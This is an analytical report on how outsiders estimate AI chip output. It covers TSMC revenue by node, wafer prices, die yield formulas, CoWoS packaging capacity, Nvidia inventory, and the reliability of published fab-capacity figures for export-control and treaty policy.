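# Estimating AI chip supply from the observable output of chip factories

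## How an AI chip is made and what outsiders can see

An AI chip is a complete packaged processor for training or running artificial intelligence models. The package contains one or more pieces of logic silicon, which do the arithmetic, and usually several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply the logic with data. The supply of these chips largely determines how much AI development can take place, and where. No company or government publishes a full count of the AI chips made each year, so analysts have to estimate it from what they can observe of the factories and their suppliers. Judging such an estimate requires knowing how a chip is made and at which points the makers stop publishing figures.

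For each step, only a few firms can meet the standard required for AI chips. US export controls have pushed Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, towards domestic suppliers, so the table lists Chinese firms separately.

| Step | Main firms outside China | Main firms in China |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon | Huawei, Cambricon |
| Most advanced lithography machines | ASML | none |
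| Logic manufacturing | TSMC, Samsung | SMIC |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT, XMC |
| Joining logic and memory | TSMC | Huawei's packaging partners |

### From design to finished wafer

Companies that design AI chips seldom manufacture them. Nvidia, the largest seller, sends a file describing the chip's physical layout to a foundry, a company whose chip factories (fabs) make chips designed by other firms. For the most advanced chips, the foundry is usually Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

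*Introduction to AI chip making in China* (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023) describes how the layout file becomes a chip. Specialists turn the file into photomasks, which work like stencils. The fab takes a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon 300 mm across, coats it with a light-sensitive chemical and exposes it to ultraviolet light through a mask. Developing the coating leaves a pattern of gaps, and the fab etches the material underneath through them. It then repeats the cycle with other masks and fresh layers of insulator, metal and semiconductor. After hundreds of steps, which take months, the wafer carries rows of identical circuits. Because a fab processes each wafer whole, the industry measures a fab's capacity in wafer starts per month, the number of blank wafers the fab begins processing in that time.

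Fabs differ in how finely they can print. A node is a generation of manufacturing process, and names such as "5 nm" no longer correspond to any dimension on the chip. Grunewald and Phenicie compare these names to 4G and 5G in mobile networks. A newer node fits more transistors into the same area. The research group Epoch AI gives a density of about 224 million transistors per square millimetre for N3P, the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips, and 113 million for the best process that SMIC has in mass production. Lithography machines account for much of that gap. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes machines that print with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Export controls keep them out of China, so SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines.

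ASML, which makes lithography machines, publishes its sales. They came to €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Gore-Langton (2026) reported in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* that the company had planned to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028. A lithography machine adds wafer capacity only after a fab has installed it, so sales are an early sign of growth. But memory makers also buy these machines, and total sales don't show which fabs received which machines.

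Fabs are large buildings, and their owners often announce them. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the company was building 13 leading-edge and packaging fabs in Taiwan and would invest a further $100 billion in Arizona. TSMC also publishes its total capacity, which exceeded 17 million wafers in 2025 (with smaller wafers converted to the 300 mm size), or roughly 1.4 million a month. This total is of little use for estimating AI chip supply because it combines very different technologies. TSMC's four largest fabs alone run everything from 3 nm back to 0.13 micrometres, a technology of the early 2000s.

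Revenue is more informative. Taiwanese listed companies publish provisional sales every month, and TSMC (2026) reported NT$514.81 billion for August 2026. Each quarter, TSMC also breaks down its wafer revenue by node. *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (박, 2026) reports total revenue of $46.72 billion for the third quarter of 2026, with 33% of wafer revenue from 3 nm and 28% from 5 nm. In the second quarter, total revenue was $40.2 billion, with 30% of wafer revenue from 3 nm and 33% from 5 nm.

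TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm revenue both include chips that are not for AI. TSMC counts its 4 nm variants as part of the 5 nm generation, which includes Nvidia's Blackwell chips and AMD's MI300 series, as heise online's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble* explains. At 3 nm, heise online's *Chip manufacturing* presumed that the largest customers before Rubin arrived were Apple, Intel, Qualcomm and MediaTek. Applying the published percentages to total revenue gives about $13 billion for 5 nm in both quarters, while 3 nm rises from about $12 billion to over $15 billion. These estimates are somewhat too high because total revenue also includes packaging. Nvidia may have been moving from Blackwell to Rubin, and Apple may have been preparing a new phone. TSMC also converts 5 nm tools to 3 nm work, as Wei said on the July call. The accounts do not separate these causes.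 The company's "high-performance computing" segment, 66% of second-quarter revenue, does little to isolate AI chips either, because it includes processors from notebook class upwards.

A list of how many wafers each customer bought would resolve most of this uncertainty, but TSMC keeps that list confidential. In its annual report for 2025, TSMC identifies its largest customers only as "Customer A", with 19% of revenue, and "Customer B", with 17%. Nvidia is the natural guess for Customer A because revenue from that customer more than doubled in a year, but TSMC does not confirm this in the report. It also identifies its suppliers of blank wafers only by letter.

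### From wafer to finished chip

After fabrication, a plant cuts the wafer into dies and tests them. A die is one rectangular piece of silicon carrying one copy of the circuit. Yield is the share of dies that work. (Packaging plants also have a yield, the share of finished packages that work.) A speck of contamination at any of the hundreds of steps can ruin a die, and a larger die is more likely to be hit by one. Epoch AI believes this is why Huawei went from two logic dies of about 665 mm² in its Ascend 910C chip to two of about 400 mm² in the newer Ascend 950.

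Yield is probably the undisclosed foundry figure that adds the most error to outside estimates. Grunewald and Phenicie cite reports that initial yields on the 3 nm processes introduced in 2022 were 10–20% for Samsung and 60–80% for TSMC. At those yields, TSMC would have obtained three to eight times as many working dies as Samsung from the same number of wafers, for dies of the same size. Such reports usually refer to a standard test chip, not a commercial product. The yields that foundries volunteer have the same weakness. Wei told analysts in July that TSMC's coming A14 process had reached close to 90% yield on a test block of memory cells, but outsiders can't use that figure to work out the yield of a large AI chip on a node in use today.

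The memory comes from other factories. An HBM stack is a pile of DRAM dies, the ordinary working memory of computers, wired together vertically. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate the market. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is still building up production, and Epoch AI regards the shortage of HBM as the tightest limit on Huawei's output in 2026. Outsiders can see memory revenue to some degree, but not how many stacks went to each chip designer.

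Packaging brings logic and memory together. In TSMC's version, called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), the logic dies and HBM stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a base with dense copper wiring that carries data between them much faster than a circuit board could. A fab cannot make a single logic die much larger than about 850 mm², so a designer who wants more silicon has to place several on one interposer. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, has two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM.

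TSMC controls nearly all CoWoS capacity, which makes packaging an attractive stage at which to count AI chips, but the company publishes little about it. StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript and summary of the January 2026 earnings call, reports that advanced packaging made up slightly over 10% of 2025 revenue. That is somewhat more than NT$380 billion, but TSMC's advanced packaging also includes a process for smartphone processors.

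Finished chips go onto circuit boards and into servers, typically four to eight per server, which then go to data centres. Outsiders can see more at this stage because Nvidia and AMD publish their revenue and anyone who gets hold of a chip can take it apart. A teardown cited by Epoch AI showed that the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, contained logic dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix.

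Nvidia and AMD report their inventories in dollars, not units, so Epoch AI has to work from dollar figures in *AI Chip Components*, a dataset that estimates how much wafer, packaging and memory supply each large designer uses. Some of that inventory is unfinished. At the end of the third quarter of 2025, the logic wafers for some Blackwell chips had left the fab, but the chips had not yet received packaging or memory. To line up sales with production, Epoch AI assumes that a chip uses its logic wafer 12 weeks before it is sold, and its packaging and HBM 8 weeks before. The group warns that these assumptions make its quarterly figures less certain than its annual ones.

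### Dies, packages and H100-equivalents

A report that a company made "a million chips" can mean a million dies or a million finished packages, and one package may hold several dies. The Ascend 950PR, a version of the Ascend 950 that Huawei had in mass production by early 2026, has two logic dies in each package. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output includes 750,000 of these chips, which would contain 1.5 million logic dies.

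Counted at the end of the packaging line, the output is 750,000 Ascend 950s. Making them took at least 1.5 million working dies, and more if some packages failed. That figure excludes the dies in the package's memory and the separate dies it appears to hold for input and output. Measured as computing power, the same output is only about 375,000 H100-equivalents. An H100-equivalent is the rated computing power of one H100, an Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022, and the Ascend 950 has roughly half that.

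An analyst who counted each die as a chip would double Huawei's output, and one who counted each die as an H100-equivalent would quadruple it. The choice of unit affects comparisons between companies even more. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million packaged chips from Huawei and 5.9 million from Nvidia, a ratio of about one to four. In H100-equivalents, the figures are 880,000 and 23 million, which puts Huawei below 4% of Nvidia. These equivalents are based on rated performance, which leaves out memory and software. Epoch AI thinks this measure overstates Huawei's performance because its software is less mature.

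### Who wants the number

Investors ask for it most often, usually by asking about capacity. On the July call, a UBS analyst asked TSMC for three years of investment plans, and TSMC said it had no number to share. When asked about the schedule for Arizona, Wei said there would be "many" fabs, then said probably four or more, including packaging plants.

Officials who run export controls need the number to judge whether the controls work. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, to foreign fabs that could make them and to the equipment for making them at home. The success of these controls depends largely on how many chips Huawei can still produce. Huawei's output is harder to estimate than Nvidia's, partly because it doesn't depend only on current factory production. Epoch AI attributes about 430,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips to HBM that the company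 had stockpiled earlier or obtained through smuggling in 2025, so even a perfect count of Chinese memory production in 2026 would miss those chips.

Governments negotiating a limit on AI computing power, and the people now designing such agreements, would be the most demanding users of these estimates. An error of 20% that an investor can tolerate may be too large for a government that suspects its rival of cheating. That government would also want evidence that its rival could not have staged.

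People sometimes confuse two disputes. The first is whether outsiders can count AI chip output at all accurately. Those who think so rely on the small number of firms and on how much these firms have to publish. Sceptics answer that the firms withhold customer allocation and yield, which an analyst needs to convert wafer output into chip counts. The second dispute is whether monitoring the leading fabs could support an international agreement. Inspectors inside a fab could see records that no analyst sees, so poor outside estimates would not rule out such an agreement. Good estimates would not be enough for one either, because the parties would still have to deal with existing chips and with a state that tries to deceive them.

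## The case that AI chip output can be counted from outside

Two of the main public sources of AI chip counts are Epoch AI, which publishes its method and most of its inputs, and SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells models of the semiconductor supply chain and publishes some of the results. Neither has TSMC's customer list, but both argue that they can do without it, because nearly every AI chip made outside China passes through the same few factories, and its design determines how much logic wafer, packaging and memory it uses. An estimate of chip sales that is much too high would mean that TSMC did more packaging than it had capacity for, and one that is much too low would mean that scarce capacity sat idle while customers were queuing for it.

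Epoch AI estimates how many wafers and how much packaging the industry supplied in each quarter. It separately estimates how many chips Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon produced, and the wafers and packaging those chips required. It compares the two partly to check its own sales figures. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* also mentions US export policy, under which exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China can be licensed only if they are shown not to reduce the capacity available to American customers. Judging this requires knowing how much capacity an H200 takes up.

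### From TSMC's revenue to wafers

The supply estimate for logic starts from TSMC's accounts. TSMC (2026) reported total revenue of $33.73 billion for the fourth quarter of 2025, with 35% of wafer revenue from the 5 nm generation and 28% from 3 nm. Epoch AI puts 5 nm wafer revenue for the quarter at $10.08 billion. Applying the 35% to total revenue, which also includes non-wafer revenue, would have given $11.8 billion, about 17% too much.

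Dividing wafer revenue by the price of a wafer gives the number of wafers. At Epoch AI's median price of $17,500, $10.08 billion of 5 nm revenue comes to 576,000 wafers. TSMC's contract prices are confidential, so Epoch AI uses a range of $16,000 to $19,000, which gives between 531,000 and 630,000 wafers. For 3 nm, $8.01 billion at a median of $20,000 gives about 400,000. Epoch AI believes TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity at 5 nm and below, so it divides the combined count by 0.9 to get a world total of roughly 1.1 million wafers for the quarter.

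SemiAnalysis has its own count of TSMC's 3 nm wafers, and Epoch AI compares the two. The last column below divides TSMC's revenue by the SemiAnalysis count to give the average price per wafer at which both sets of figures would agree.

| Quarter of 2025 | 3 nm wafer revenue | Epoch AI's count | SemiAnalysis's count | Price that would reconcile them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.87bn | 244,000 | 215,000 | $22,700 |
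| Second | $6.03bn | 302,000 | 285,000 | $21,200 |
| Third | $6.64bn | 332,000 | 300,000 | $22,100 |
| Fourth | $8.01bn | 400,000 | 385,000 | $20,800 |

Over the year the counts differ by about 8%, which is close for a quantity that TSMC does not publish. Epoch AI's count is higher every quarter, and in two quarters the price that would reconcile the counts is above $22,000, the top of Epoch AI's range for 3 nm, so its fixed price is probably somewhat low. Epoch AI suggests that the true average changes from quarter to quarter as customers and versions of the process change.

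Price becomes a bigger problem when an analyst applies the method to later years. TSMC's total revenue reached $46.72 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with 33% of wafer revenue from 3 nm. If wafers still brought in about 85% of the total, as they did at the end of 2025, 3 nm revenue was around $13 billion. At $20,000 a wafer, that would be 655,000 wafers, nearly double the figure of a year earlier. Some of the increase is real, because TSMC has been converting 5 nm tools to 3 nm work. But a shortage of factory space limited 3 nm growth, so output is unlikely to have doubled, and higher prices probably explain part of the increase. An analyst has to estimate the price again each year because no price series is published.

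### Packaging capacity

TSMC doesn't publish revenue or capacity for CoWoS, so Epoch AI relies on trade analysts' figures for how many wafers TSMC could package per month at the end of each year: 13,000–16,000 for 2023, 35,000–40,000 for 2024, 65,000–75,000 for 2025 and 90,000–110,000 for 2026. (The next section discusses how reliable these figures are.) A "wafer" here is a 300 mm disc of interposers, not logic dies.

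Epoch AI assumes that TSMC's capacity grows steadily between year-end estimates. At the midpoints of the estimated ranges, capacity rose from 37,500 wafers a month to 70,000 over 2025, an average of about 54,000 a month, or 645,000 for the year. The same calculation gives just over a million wafers for 2026 if TSMC reaches the capacity that analysts expect by December. The assumption is crude because factories add machines in batches. The resulting error matters most for single quarters, and much of it cancels out over a full year.

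### From wafers to finished chips

The two supply figures are in wafers, so Epoch AI has to convert its chip counts into wafers as well. For logic, the formula is:

logic wafers = chips × dies per chip ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

Epoch AI writes it without "dies per chip" because it folds that number into the count of dies per wafer. Packaging yield appears because a failed package usually takes its logic dies with it, so the fab must make extra dies to replace them. For packaging, the formula is:

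CoWoS wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

An analyst can estimate the number of dies on a wafer from the size of the die. A common approximation, with *d* for the usable diameter of the wafer and *A* for the area of the die, is:

dies per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)

The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area. The second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge, where rectangles don't fit into a circle.

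Yield depends on how many defects the process leaves behind. The simplest model assumes that defects land at random and that a single one ruins a die. If *D* is the average number of defects per square centimetre, the share of dies with none is:

die yield ≈ e^(−A × D)

At 0.05 defects per square centimetre, 95% of 1 cm² dies, about the size of a phone processor, would work, compared with 67% of 8 cm² dies. Real yields on large AI dies can be higher than this formula suggests, because defects tend to cluster and designers include spare circuits so that they can switch off a faulty part and still sell the die.

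Suppose a fab finishes 10,000 wafers for a chip with two large dies, similar in layout to Nvidia's Blackwell. Suppose also that each die is 814 mm², the size *AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) gives for the H100. That is close to the size limit of 26 by 33 mm.

1. Epoch AI assumes that the outer 3 mm of a wafer is unusable, which leaves a diameter of 294 mm. The formula gives 83 − 23, or about 60 dies per wafer. The batch therefore contains 600,000 dies.
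2. At 0.05 defects per square centimetre, about two-thirds of them work. That leaves 400,000.
3. Each chip needs two, so the packaging plant can attempt 200,000 chips.
4. If 95% of the packages work, the result is 190,000 finished chips, or 19 per logic wafer.

The defect density in this example is an assumption. Epoch AI gives a typical range of 50–85% for die yield on advanced processes. An outsider would also have to estimate the number of wafers, here by dividing $175 million of revenue by $17,500 per wafer to get 10,000. The table varies die yield and the number of wafers and keeps packaging yield at 95%.

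| Die yield | $19,000 per wafer (9,200 wafers) | $17,500 (10,000 wafers) | $16,000 (10,900 wafers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 131,000 chips | 143,000 | 156,000 |
| 67% | 175,000 | 190,000 | 208,000 |
| 85% | 223,000 | 242,000 | 265,000 |

The same revenue could correspond to anywhere from 131,000 to 265,000 chips, depending mostly on die yield. Price changes the estimate by less than 10% in either direction, and a packaging yield of 90% instead of 95% would lower the central estimate only to 180,000.

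The two corners of the table are unlikely because both assumptions would have to be wrong in the same direction. To account for this, Epoch AI runs its model 10,000 times, each time drawing every uncertain input from its range, and reports the interval that contains 90% of the results. The model Epoch AI describes draws each input independently, so the interval is narrower than it would be if errors tended to occur together, for example if analysts were too optimistic about the yield of several chips made on the same process.

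Uncertainty about yield matters less for Nvidia than the table suggests, because Epoch AI starts from the number of chips sold, which it infers from Nvidia's revenue and product prices, and works back to wafers. An error in yield then changes the estimate of how many wafers Nvidia used (between 7,800 and 13,300 for 190,000 chips) but not the number of chips. Epoch AI has similar starting points for the other companies, such as Amazon's disclosure of how many Trainium2 chips it had and remarks about Google's chips by Broadcom, which helps produce them. An analyst without sales figures has to estimate chips from wafers, so the full uncertainty about yield carries over to the chip count.

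*The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), published by SemiAnalysis, estimates how many more AI chips could be made if TSMC gave them a quarter of the 437,000 3 nm wafers planned for smartphones in 2026. Its estimate is about 0.7 million more of Nvidia's Rubin chips or 1.5 million more of Google's TPU v7. That is only six or seven Rubins per wafer, compared with 19 chips in the worked example, even though both chips have two very large compute dies. Poor yield is unlikely to explain the difference, because it would mean that little more than a fifth of the dies ended up in finished chips. The calculation probably includes, for each Rubin, a share of the processors and network chips that surround it in a server rack, which the article says have also moved to 3 nm. Anyone who used the figure of six or seven without knowing this would greatly underestimate Nvidia's output.

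### Time lags and unsold chips

The lag between making a chip's components and selling the chip matters because CoWoS capacity nearly doubled during 2025. Comparing 2025 sales with 2025 capacity would therefore understate how fully the industry was using its capacity.

Epoch AI assumes that TSMC completes a chip's logic wafer about 10 weeks before the chip is sold, and that packaging begins about 8 weeks before the sale. Chips sold in the first 10 weeks of a 13-week quarter therefore used wafers completed in the previous quarter. If sales are spread evenly, these chips make up ten-thirteenths, or 77%, of the quarter's sales, so Epoch AI assigns that share of the logic wafers to the previous quarter. For packaging, it uses a rounder two-thirds.

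For logic, Epoch AI has used these 10 weeks, the 12 weeks mentioned earlier and, in a separate analysis, 16 weeks. The figures may differ partly because they measure different periods. The 10 weeks start when a finished wafer leaves the fab, because TSMC records the revenue then, so they exclude fabrication, which takes months.

Patel and colleagues describe another practice that complicates the timing. TSMC can stop work on a customer's wafers just short of completion and keep them in a die bank, a stock held for later packaging. TSMC records no revenue until it completes the last steps, and the wafers do not appear in the customer's inventory either. In 2023 Nvidia ordered H100 wafers well before TSMC had the capacity to package them, at a time when TSMC's 5 nm lines were less than 70% busy. A revenue-based count misses such wafers while they stay in the bank, but a count at the packaging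 stage would include them, because they must be packaged to become chips.

Finished but unsold chips are harder to account for, because they have used up wafers and packaging without producing any revenue. Epoch AI looks for them in company accounts. At the end of January 2026, Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory, made up of $3.8 billion of raw materials, $8.8 billion of unfinished products and $8.8 billion of finished ones. Epoch AI assumes that AI chips make up 70–80% of the inventory, in line with their share of revenue. It then divides by the estimated cost of making one chip, not its selling price, because accounting rules value inventory at cost. It also has to guess how far along the unfinished chips were. It assumes that 70% had entered packaging, although it assumed half in the separate analysis.

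The largest known stock consisted of H200s, an older model that Nvidia hoped to sell in China once the US government allowed it. BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia sounds out TSMC on new H200 chip order* (2025) carries a Reuters report that Nvidia had 700,000 of them at the end of 2025, including about 100,000 combined with an Nvidia central processor. At Epoch AI's estimated cost of $3,480 each, they account for about $2.45 billion of the finished inventory. Epoch AI subtracts that amount to avoid counting it again as Blackwell chips. It then spreads the H200s over the quarters in which Nvidia probably completed them, with 45% in the third quarter of 2025.

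An H200 package has one logic die and six stacks of memory, and about 27 packages fit on a CoWoS wafer. An estimate based only on sales would have missed the unsold H200s, which at a packaging yield of 95% would have used around 27,000 packaging wafers, or 7% of the 377,000 that Epoch AI attributes to Nvidia for the year.

The conversion from dollars to chips has passed one test. In April 2025 new US restrictions stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of H20 inventory. Epoch AI divided that amount by its estimate of the chip's cost and got 600,000 to 700,000 chips. TrendForce (2025), a Taiwanese market research firm, relayed a Reuters report that gave the same range for the stockpile. The two figures rest on very different evidence, an accounting charge and unnamed sources, so their agreement gives the conversion some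 support. But the test covered only one chip, an old design with well-known components.

The correction works less well for other companies. AMD sells many products besides AI chips, and Epoch AI can only narrow the AI chip share of AMD's inventory to between 15% and 70%. Google and Amazon leave unfinished chips on their manufacturing partners' books, so Epoch AI has no inventory to examine and probably underestimates what the two companies use.

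### Why packaging was the better gauge in 2025

The main weakness of the wafer count is that AI chips make up only a small share of it. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to about 3.8 million 3–5 nm wafers worldwide in 2025, and it estimates that the four designers used about 10% of them, or some 380,000. The rest went into phones, laptops, network equipment and other products, and Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers than all four designers together. If a slightly wrong price put the total off by 5%, the error would be 190,000 wafers, half the number used for AI chips. Subtracting the wafers used for other products from the total would therefore not give a usable estimate of AI chip production.

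Those who do the counting accept this and point to packaging. As early as 2023, Patel and colleagues argued that CoWoS and memory were the stages to watch. TSMC had logic wafers to spare, but almost every advanced AI chip needed high-bandwidth memory, almost all such memory needed CoWoS, and AI already accounted for most of the demand for both. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used about 87% of CoWoS capacity in 2025. An error of 5% in that capacity is about 32,000 wafers, only 6% of what the four designers used. (Memory offers a similar check, which a later section examines.)

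Each chip in the worked example has two dies of 814 mm² and eight memory stacks of 11 by 11 mm, so it needs an interposer of at least 2,600 mm². About 13 of these interposers fit on a wafer, so attempting to make 200,000 chips takes about 15,400 CoWoS wafers. At the end of 2025, that was more than a fifth of a month's packaging capacity, while the 10,000 logic wafers were less than 3% of a month's supply.

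Packaging figures can therefore rule out claims that the logic figures would allow. If Nvidia had made 10 million two-die chips in 2025, it would have needed about 530,000 logic wafers, or 14% of the world's supply, which it could in principle have bought by outbidding phone makers. But it would also have needed about 810,000 CoWoS wafers, and TSMC could process only about 645,000 that year for all its customers. A report of that output would have to be wrong unless TSMC's actual capacity was at least a quarter higher than that figure, or Nvidia had found a very large packaging plant that analysts had overlooked.

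A capacity limit is most informative when the factory is full. Epoch AI finds that the four designers used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the fourth quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025, but between 83% and 86% in the rest of 2025, after TSMC had expanded. When there is slack, capacity gives only a maximum. The remainder may be other customers' chips, idle machines or a mistake in the model, and Epoch AI cannot tell which. In many of the model's runs for the first quarter of 2025, though, the chips need more packaging than existed, so the capacity figure, the chip count or the timing must be slightly wrong for that quarter. The model almost never produces this result for 2025 as a whole, which is a good reason to rely on annual figures.

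Epoch AI's own publications give different shares, mostly because they compare the chips with wafers from different months. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI puts the four designers at about 12% of logic wafers and more than 90% of CoWoS. That analysis uses the 16-week lag for logic, so it compares the chips with wafers made between September 2024 and August 2025, when the industry was smaller. It puts that supply at 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers, and 12% of it is 380,000 to 420,000, close to the 380,000 above. The 90% of CoWoS likewise applies to a total of 580,000 to 625,000 wafers instead of 645,000. The estimates of what AI chips used are therefore nearly the same.

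The difference is larger for 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) gives about 11% of logic wafers for both 2024 and 2025, while the methodology gives 7.1% for 2024. A change of window would not easily explain this gap, so the logic share for 2024 is best treated as uncertain.

TSMC's management has given a higher figure than Epoch AI's estimate. According to Futurum Group's *TSMC Q4 FY 2025 Results and FY 2026 Outlook Signal AI-Led Growth*, management said that AI accelerators brought in a high-teens percentage of revenue in 2025, which would be more than $20 billion of TSMC's total of about $120 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers' chips used $15.3 billion of TSMC's output, made up of $7.0 billion of logic wafers and $8.3 billion of CoWoS. The gap is roughly a quarter to a third of TSMC's figure. TSMC's category covers customers outside the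 four, and it may include services such as testing. AI designers may also pay more per wafer than Epoch AI assumes. If these differences don't explain the whole gap, Epoch AI has undercounted the chips. The gap deserves more attention than the close agreement among analysts, because TSMC is the only party here that knows the actual amount.

### The move to 3 nm

Until 2026, most AI chips used the 5 nm generation, and phone chips accounted for most 3 nm production. Nvidia's Rubin, Google's newer TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 all use 3 nm. Chiam and colleagues estimated in March 2026 that AI would take just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027, leaving little for phones and personal computers. They also judged that logic wafers had replaced packaging as the main limit on production.

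These percentages are not comparable with Epoch AI's 10%, which also covers the 5 nm generation and counts only the AI chips of four designers, while SemiAnalysis includes the central processors and network chips that go into AI servers. Still, AI's share is clearly rising, which makes estimates based on wafer counts more accurate. If AI takes 86% of a node's wafers, a 5% error in the total produces an error of about 6% in AI's part, the same as for packaging in 2025.

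Supply is also unlikely to jump without warning. Chiam and colleagues explain that TSMC lacks cleanroom space, the dust-free floor area where the machines stand, and has to build more before it can install equipment. They expected the shortage to last two years. 张 (2026) reports in *台积电法说会* that TSMC announced another 3 nm fab in Tainan on its October call, with volume production planned only for the first half of 2028. Its second fab in Arizona should start in the third quarter of 2027. An analyst can therefore put a ceiling on 3 nm output well in advance, but only an approximate one, because TSMC may exceed its nominal capacity. SemiAnalysis expects it to run these lines at more than 100% of that capacity in the second half of 2026, partly by sending some processing steps to other fabs.

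The share of that output that becomes AI chips is less certain, because TSMC doesn't disclose how it divides the wafers. Some AI-related wafers are also used for other kinds of chips. On TSMC's July call, Wei said that AI agents were reviving demand for central processors in data centres, and these processors compete for some of the same wafers.

The 3 nm count also leaves out many AI chips made on other nodes. SemiAnalysis expected Blackwell, which uses the 5 nm generation, to outsell Rubin throughout 2026. AMD is making the compute dies of its MI400 on 2 nm, which Epoch AI's dataset does not yet cover. That node contributed 3% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 8% in the third, according to 黃 (2026), in *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%*. Analysts will need a price and a yield for it, and both are hardest to estimate when a process is new.

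TSMC's packaging output is becoming a less complete measure of AI chip supply because, as Chiam and colleagues note, TSMC is no longer the only practical choice for packaging. Nvidia turned to Amkor, an American packaging company, for H200s bound for China, and some Google and Amazon chips use Intel's alternative to CoWoS. A count of TSMC's packaging would miss these chips, but their logic dies still come from TSMC's fabs, so an analyst who tracks both stages can notice the shift to other packagers.

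## The case that published capacity figures are too weak for policy

An analyst who uses packaging to check AI chip counts needs to know TSMC's CoWoS capacity, which TSMC does not publish. The usual figures come from banks, newspapers and market-research firms such as TrendForce, Counterpoint and DIGITIMES, and most of these sources don't explain their methods. No prominent critic seems to have argued at length that such figures are too weak for policy, but people who use them have raised several objections, and tracing a figure to its origin reveals others.

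### How the databases are built

The best-documented capacity data come from SEMI, the trade association for makers of chip equipment and materials. Its *World Fab Forecast* (2026) covers more than 1,600 fabs, including over 145 that may start volume production in 2026 or later. According to SEMI, its analysts start with public information such as investment plans and announced opening dates, then question company executives, visit sites and follow accounts and press releases. An undated description of the forecast mentions up to 50 inquiries a week, or at most about 2,600 a year. SEMI also adds up the construction and equipment spending each project needs and compares it with a survey of equipment sales.

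Governments use this work. *The Chip Landscape*, published in December 2025 by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, combines SEMI's data with two other commercial databases and the OECD's own desk research. It covers 1,433 fabs, of which 1,326 were in production, according to a summary of the report. The OECD warns that findings of this kind rely largely on the "accuracy, completeness and correctness" of the commercial databases. Its contracts with the providers also restrict what it can publish about individual firms, so readers cannot check the totals fab by fab.

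SEMI's forecast covers only wafer fabs, not packaging plants. For CoWoS, analysts depend on less formal sources, often the companies that sell TSMC its packaging machines. A supplier knows its own orders and can estimate how much capacity they will add, but it has limited knowledge of future orders. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, attributes the figure of 200,000 wafers a month to "market chatter". The same article reports that equipment makers were still waiting for TSMC to divide up its orders, and that delivery would take at least seven to nine months.

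### Where capacity figures mislead

Capacity is the amount a factory could process, which can differ a lot from what it does process. In 2023 TSMC's 5 nm lines were less than 70% busy, so an estimate that treated capacity as output would have been more than 40% too high. SemiAnalysis expects TSMC to exceed its nominal 3 nm capacity in late 2026, and if so, the same mistake would make an estimate too low.

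Wafer starts also differ from finished wafers, especially while a fab is growing. Suppose a fab steadily raises its starts from 60,000 to 90,000 a month over a year, and each wafer takes three months. In the last month it finishes only about 82,500, even if it scraps none. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* mixes the two measures. TSMC had said that the first-year output capacity of its 2 nm process would be 45% higher than that of its first 3 nm process. Tom's Hardware applied the 45% to press reports of about 60,000 wafer *starts* a month at 3 nm and got around 90,000 starts for 2 nm. The article adds "if the reports are accurate", but a reader who sees the 90,000 elsewhere could easily mistake it for TSMC's own figure.

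Capacity figures can also mislead when their units differ. A 200 mm wafer has 44% of the area of a 300 mm one, so the same capacity looks 2.25 times larger in 200 mm equivalents. With CoWoS, people more often confuse whose capacity a figure includes. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) relays an estimate that the whole industry could approach 200,000 wafers a month, including 50,000–60,000 from TSMC's partners. Chen's estimate of 200,000 is for TSMC alone, in 2027.

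Databases also include fabs that do not exist yet. In March 2023 SEMI's list of 300 mm fabs had 366 entries, of which 108 were only planned, according to Design & Reuse. SEMI does rate how likely such projects are to go ahead, and its *Fabs Valued at Nearly $50 Billion to Start Construction in 2020* (2019) gave a low probability to eight of the 18 fabs due to start construction in 2020. Adding all the planned fabs into one total discards these ratings. Plans can change even when a fab is under construction. Tom's Hardware lists TSMC's second fab in Kumamoto, Japan, as stalled, and TSMC has switched the fab's planned technology from the 7 nm class to 3 nm.

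### One figure traced to its origin

Epoch AI uses a range of 90,000–110,000 wafers a month for CoWoS capacity at the end of 2026, citing DIGITIMES and SemiWiki, a chip-industry website. The SemiWiki source is a forum post, Nenni's *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026*, which reproduces a newsletter called SEMI VISION. The newsletter gives no method for its figures. It dates from December 2024, judging by its references to a permit granted on 3 December and construction that began "in May this year".

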